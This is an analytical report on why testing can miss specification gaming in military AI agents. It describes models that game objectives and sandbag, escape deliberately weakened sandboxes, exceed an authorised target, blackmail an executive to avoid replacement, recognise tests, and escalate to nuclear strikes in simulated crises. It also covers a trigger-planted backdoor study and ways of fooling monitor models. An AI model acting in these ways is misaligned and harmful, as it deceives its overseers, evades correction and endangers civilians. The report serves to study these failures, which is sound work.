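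Suppose an exploit appears only when two raids arrive from opposite directions within a minute of each other, which happens in one mission in 1,000. Three hundred random trials would miss it about 74 percent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). A tester who suspected this trigger could stage it and see the exploit in a single trial. Even if the exploit followed the trigger only half the time, five staged trials would have a 97 percent chance of showing it. A good guess about the trigger therefore helps far more than extra random trials. The engineers who wrote the reward function and built the simulator are probably best placed to make that guess.

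Testers who don't suspect a particular exploit can still do better than random sampling. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent, such as jamming or darkness, can combine in 1,024 ways, but six well-chosen trials are enough to include every combination of any two conditions. This works if faults come from one or two conditions at a time, which Richard and colleagues say nobody has confirmed for teams of AI agents. The six trials could easily miss an exploit that needed four conditions together.

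The formula also requires independent trials. Suppose 30 copies of an agent each fly ten missions, and each copy keeps its memory between missions. If a copy that has learned the exploit uses it every time, the 300 missions count as only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 percent to almost 10 percent.

CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained language models to behave normally except when they received a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Because the researchers planted this behaviour deliberately, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

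Testing for a known trigger is much more productive. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers get, did so 48 percent of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence of improvement on such tasks. But if Astra's result came from 100 runs, its true rate on them could still be 3 percent, and the test doesn't establish its rate on other kinds of task. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published account of how it tested the model, likewise warns in an added note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

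### Systems that can tell a test from a mission

A system can behave differently in a test without understanding what a test is, as Charles Ofria found with his digital organisms. A test range has many recognisable features, including its location, a small stock of target drones and an absence of civilian aircraft. A learned controller could come to behave differently there if its training favoured doing so, but there seems to be no public example of a weapon that does.

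The possibility is much less remote with language models. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Given one transcript of each type, the models ranked the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. These figures measure how well models can distinguish tests from real use when asked, not how often they make the distinction unprompted. The transcripts also came from chats and programming, so they are only indirect evidence about military staff work.

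Recent system cards suggest that models are becoming more aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares an underlying model with Fable 5.2. Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its automated behaviour tests alongside readings of the model's internal states, and linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found signs of awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The two companies' percentages are not comparable because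 they are based on different tests and definitions.

A model's awareness of being tested can distort results in either direction. It might behave well because it suspects a test, or behave badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it published a malicious package. It might also look more capable than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers. Or it might underperform on purpose, as Mowshowitz suspects GPT-6.2 Astra did in some biology tests.

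### How much awareness changes behaviour

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they think they are being tested. CNAS reports that when Anthropic suppressed the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with evaluation awareness, the model became more prone to misbehave. In peralice's experiment, adding one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but the previous version, Fable 5.1, only went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

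However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test. It also cites work showing that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

Anthropic's own figures give another reason not to attribute every good result to awareness. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping from a deliberately weakened enclosure. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the enclosure in 21 percent of scenarios, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3 percent. Yet awareness shaped a choice in 35 percent of Mythos 5.1's transcripts and 36 percent of Opus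 5.5's. If awareness were the main reason for good behaviour, the two models should have escaped about equally often. The two sets of figures come from different tests, so this is suggestive at best. Cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic's card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

Even a moderate effect would make a clean test record unreliable evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose an agent games its objective in 10 percent of real missions, recognises 95 percent of tests, and behaves well whenever it recognises one. It would game only 0.5 percent of tests, and would have about a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without gaming any. Testers who saw that clean record would put its failure rate below 1 percent, when the true rate was 10 percent. An agent that gamed at the same rate but never recognised a test would have practically no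 chance of a clean record.

Testers can make tests more realistic, although Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Testers can also adjust a model's internal states, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, but an armed force that rents a commercial model usually can't access those states. Sometimes the right response is to give no verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's output mentioned the possibility of a test too often for the results to be reliable.

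### Exploits that arise after fielding

Tests done before fielding can't catch exploits that develop later. Retraining a weapon usually triggers new tests, but a change in an agent's memory may not.

Richard and colleagues give the invented example of an agent that maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group. When one officer relieves another, the agent carries over its earlier inferences and sightings without marking which are which. The version number stays the same, so nobody orders a new test. An agent that kept a record of which of its suggestions officers approved could similarly drift towards suggestions that are easy to approve. That would resemble gaming, even without any training since the test.

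One proposed check is to keep a frozen copy of the system as it was when it passed, and regularly give it and the fielded system the same sample of real inputs. If the two begin to disagree, something in the fielded system has changed. This seems practical, since running a second copy of a software agent is fairly cheap. But it cannot show which copy is right, and nobody has worked out how much disagreement should trigger a new test. An automatic monitor that keeps updating its baseline to match recent behaviour will also miss gradual drift.

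### What testers can still claim about agents

For their review, published in August 2026, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted the 240 testing practices. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. Three of the eight assumptions are that testers can specify the system's behaviour, its inputs and the tools it connects to. The others are that repeated trials are independent, that results stay valid until someone declares a change, that the objective stays fixed, that tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave, and that a human operator can supervise the system.

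The assumption of a fixed objective matters most for gaming. In another invented scenario, an agent reorders priorities across several levels of command during a campaign. It might do so because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread what the commander wants, and the new list would look the same either way. Testers have no agreed measure of whether an agent has kept to its objective.

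The assumption that safe parts make a safe whole fails more measurably. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two language models. Alone, each model complied with harmful requests less than 3 percent of the time, but together they produced unsafe results 43 percent of the time. The attacker was looking for such a combination, so a planning system made of several agents may be far less unsafe. Even so, good test results for each agent alone would still be poor evidence that the agents are safe together.

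Richard and colleagues identify ten narrower claims that testers might support, though some of the methods are immature. One is that an agent can handle a single bounded mission. Makers of self-driving cars already make similar claims when they specify the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle. Such a claim is harder to support for a battle, because the enemy will look for conditions outside those specified. Another claim is that testers can recognise a bad plan from the steps that produced it, even if the final answer looks acceptable. Language models can help to read those steps, but one experiment found that rewriting an agent's reasoning, without changing its actions, could raise the rate at which models wrongly passed or flagged its work by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using these models to sort cases for human attention, not to certify a system.

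Testers might also claim that software will block the agent from taking certain actions, such as assigning a strike without authorisation. This form of run-time assurance would limit the damage from a wrong aim without correcting the aim.

The review covers only public documents, so classified programmes may already have better methods, and experienced testers know things that they never write down. It also draws on about a dozen interviews with people found through personal contacts. Most importantly, its claim that the eight assumptions would weaken is inferred from the properties of agents and was not checked with military tests. The review is good evidence that the published methods leave gaps, but it can't show how often a bad system would get through them. It also leaves human supervision for later work, although armed forces rely on it heavily when they promise that commanders will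 stay in charge.

### Which systems present testing covers

Present testing works well for missiles, vehicles and other systems with physical results that anyone can check. Most fielded weapons of this kind also had little opportunity to learn an exploit. The main weakness of this testing is the cost of live trials. Few armed forces could afford 300 firings of an expensive missile, so rare failures could easily go undetected even if every trial succeeds.

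Fighter-pilot software that learned in a simulator is a harder case, and flight tests are the right way to look for flaws that simulators share. But 21 clean flights, as many as the X-62A had made by September 2023, would rule out only failure rates above about 13 percent, and only if every flight used the same software. Testers will never fly enough random missions in aircraft like these, so they will have to rely on staging situations they suspect will expose flaws.

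A tester can check a network-defence agent by attacking the network, because the tester will know whether the attack worked, whatever the agent reports. The test has to record every break-in, including those the agent cleans up before anyone looks. Even then, the agent may recognise that it is on a practice network.

Present tests are weakest for language-model agents that rank targets or draft plans. An armed force can run such an agent thousands of times for much less than the price of a few missiles, so testers can usually get a large enough sample. But they often can't establish the right answer, the model may distinguish the test from ordinary use, and the agent may change soon afterwards. Present tests would probably catch crude gaming in these agents and miss much of the rest. Testers would probably learn more about a targeting agent by mixing a few dozen old cases, whose true outcomes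 are now known, into its ordinary work than by running a standard test a thousand more times.

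## How a gamed objective could lead to harm or escalation

An exploit that gets past the tests may still do little damage. A patrol drone that has learned to circle wherever its sensors report the most activity wastes fuel and misses what happens elsewhere. A similar flaw in software that chooses targets could kill people, and if the victims belonged to a country that was not yet fighting, their deaths could widen the war.

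### What turns an exploit into harm

A rough formula separates the main factors:

harm ≈ copies × bad actions per copy per day × days until somebody stops them × harm per action

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy of a program takes two bad actions a day. If operators run one copy and stop it after a day, it will have taken two bad actions. If 50 copies run for 30 days, they will have taken 3,000.

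How much harm an action can do depends mostly on the system's authority. Software that ranks targets can lead to a death only if an officer accepts the ranking, whereas an air-defence battery in automatic mode fires unless an operator intervenes. CNAS expects systems to be given more authority as they become more capable, because a good planning system is more useful when it is connected to command systems, and a good hacking agent is more useful when it has access to the open internet.

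Speed increases the number of bad actions and leaves less time to catch each one. If a model suggests 1,000 targets in a day, one officer reviewing them around the clock would have 86 seconds for each. How soon someone stops the system depends on whether operators can judge its output, and a missed drone is much easier to judge than a doubtful intelligence report.

When copies of a system share a fault, they also can't back each other up. Suppose two air-defense batteries guard a city and each misses one drone in ten. If their faults are independent, about one drone in 100 gets past both, but if they share a fault, as many as one in ten could. CNAS therefore recommends that agencies buy models from at least two independent developers. This helps but doesn't guarantee different faults, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real websites that shared a name with a fictional target.

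An exploit that would appear by chance in one engagement in 1,000 could appear in every engagement that matters, on every copy of the system at once, if an enemy learns what triggers it. In a crisis between nuclear powers, a single bad action may be enough to cause escalation, because the other side sees a strike and has to guess whether anyone intended it.

### The gunfire scenario and others like it

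Colijn and Podar imagine a system that is supposed to reduce enemy presence by minimising the sound of gunfire. It starts attacking other sources of loud noise, including construction sites and fireworks. They present this as reward hacking but do not describe the training that would lead to it.

A gamed objective could lead to harm if, for example, a simulator's microphones recorded every bang as a gunshot and the system earned a point for each bang it prevented. Suppose a construction site makes 200 bangs a day and never moves, while a rifleman makes 20 and hides. Training would favour destroying the site, which earns ten times as many points, unless the designers subtracted points for harming civilians. This would be specification gaming, because the score would rise without the enemy becoming any weaker.

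However, Colijn and Podar write that the system interprets the noises as potential threats, which sounds more like misclassification than gaming. A system trained only against soldiers might mistake fireworks for gunfire when it first hears them. A perfect gunfire detector would stop that mistake, but a system that games the count would find another way to do so, such as driving the fighting out of the microphones' range.

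The table applies the same question to their other scenarios, except the drone that follows aid convoys, which is closer to goal misgeneralisation. The training set-ups are guesses.

| Scenario | Training that could produce it | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| A drone strikes its target in a crowded market | Points for targets destroyed, with no penalty for civilian deaths | Gaming through a missing cost |
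| A weapon that adapts during a war moves on to civilian bridges and power plants | Points for any fall in enemy supplies | Gaming, if its designers meant to spare them |
| A surveillance system reports enemies who aren't there | Operators keep the copies that report the most enemies | Gaming of the operators' count |
| A unit told to defend a position ignores an order to withdraw | Points for every minute it holds on, so that obeying ends the points | Gaming, or an untrained situation if the simulator had no such orders |

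The scenario of the adapting weapon is the least plausible as written. To learn during a campaign, the weapon would need somebody to measure enemy supplies after each strike, and it would get far fewer trials than in a simulator. It would more likely have learned the behavior in training. In the false-reports scenario, Colijn and Podar suppose that the system wants to avoid being shut down for underperforming. But operators who shut down systems that appear to underperform would select for false reports even if no system had that aim.

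Most scenarios in which gaming leads to harm require a simulator that includes civilians or withdrawal orders and a score that leaves them out. A reviewer could probably spot the omission by comparing the score with the simulator.

### The Patriot accidents

Real accidents with automated weapons have had more ordinary causes than a gamed objective. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure at Dhahran on 25 February 1991 to an error in how the battery's computer converted clock time for use in calculations. The conversion lost about 0.0034 seconds for every hour the system ran. The computer used the time to predict where an incoming missile would appear next, so the longer the battery ran, the further from the missile it looked.

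| Hours running | Error in time (seconds) | Error in predicted position (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the Patriot system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and it never engaged the missile that killed 28 soldiers.

The army had designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours, so nobody expected such long runs. Israeli data revealed the drift two weeks before the attack. The project office corrected the software within five days, then warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The operators could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, but nobody had told them they needed to. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day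 after the attack, and the army ran an endurance test only afterwards.

The accidents of 2003 involved a different fault. On 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the battery had classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had also failed without the crew's knowledge.

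The battery's operators had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on reacting quickly and trusting the system rather than on spotting false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The American investigation found that the operators had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

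On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a third incident, a Patriot wrongly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the Patriot's radar. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, still called Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. SpaceNews reports that the board also concluded that Patriots had too much autonomy and that operators should have had more say in choosing targets.

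By 2003 the Pentagon had apparently known of the weakness and left it in place, so that year's deaths cannot be blamed only on a gap in testing. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board, which called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. In 1991, by contrast, the developers had not tested for long enough.

These accidents are good evidence that serious faults reach fielded systems and that crews may be unable to correct them in time, but they are not good evidence that specification gaming reaches fielded systems.

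### Language models in simulated crises

There is no comparable record of AI systems widening wars, so researchers have used simulations. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), five language models advised or led simulated nations. All five showed some escalation, though violent or nuclear actions were rare.

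In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

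All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that represented accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear action with a more extreme one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* specifically criticizes this rule.

The rules of the game explain much of this. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Some of the briefings also strongly encouraged the use of nuclear weapons. One told the models that success required "decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, the games with deadlines also had more threatening briefings, so Payne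 could not fully separate the two effects.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the escalation to training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to accept defeat. Governments also tend to publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on these texts would have learned from many arguments for escalation and few for backing down.

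*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) partly supports this explanation. In its experiment, nine models advised a fictional country that could win immediately by launching a nuclear strike, with no risk of retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians and said that the country's leaders expected to win. In one version, the country was already certain to win without a strike. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 English runs of that version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

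Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. The rules and the rewards for winning were the same, so the difference must come from something the model had learned, probably from Japanese writing about nuclear war. But language made little difference to five of the nine models, which launched in most runs.

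The largest study reported less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 expert-written scenarios. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation and offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, but every model chose actual use in less than 2 percent.

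The answers were also unstable. All five runs of the same escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10 percent when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may reflect the countries' real policies. They had no human answers for comparison, so the study can't show whether the models are more aggressive than officials would be.

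Rates of 2 percent per answer and 95 percent per game are closer than they look. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. That is still far below 95 percent, and differences between the models can't explain the whole gap, because all three studies tested GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study and in every English run of Touchent's game. The scenario therefore seems to matter most, and training text seems to have a smaller influence on some models.

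None of these studies shows a model gaming its objective. The researchers did not train the models on the results of the crises, and Jensen and colleagues did not give them a score. The needless strike in Touchent's study comes closest, because it satisfies an instruction to win in a way that almost no government would want. But Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move.

The studies suggest how gaming could lead to escalation. If a developer trained a crisis adviser to gain territory under Payne's rules, training would reinforce the more forceful options, whatever the developer wanted the adviser to do in a real crisis. The rules reduce a side's forces after heavy fighting but include no penalty for civilian deaths.

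### Whether misalignment differs from unreliability

CNAS gives three reasons to treat misalignment, its term for a system pursuing the wrong objective, as a separate problem from unreliability. Misalignment may get worse as systems become more capable, tests may not reveal it, and the errors it causes are more likely to build on one another.

The Patriot accidents weaken the first two. The 2003 batteries applied overly broad criteria for hostile missiles, and a more accurate interceptor would have made that mistake deadlier. The 1991 clock error would not have shown up in a short test. Both were ordinary faults in conventional software.

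The third reason is stronger. Suppose a logistics program makes 100 shipments, each wrong by one tonne. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the total will typically be off by about 10 tonnes (the square root of 100). If the program has learned to favour one depot, all the errors are in that depot's favour and it ends up with 100 tonnes too much. But the clock error also grew steadily in one direction, so this pattern can show that a fault is systematic but not whether it comes from a learned objective or a bug.

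CNAS also says that a misaligned system is more likely to work against attempts to correct it, which a clock error cannot do. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment that CNAS cites, leading models regularly blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. CNAS accepts that critics had reason to call the scenario unrealistic, and that misbehaviour had so far been more severe in experiments than in real use. It replies that misbehaviour in a contrived test is still a failure. That is true, but the test doesn't show how often a fielded system would resist its operators.

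Repair time is a more practical difference. Engineers corrected the clock error within five days, but fixing a wrong learned objective would probably require retraining and retesting the system. In the meantime, a commander would have to restrict the system, switch it off or keep using it with the fault.
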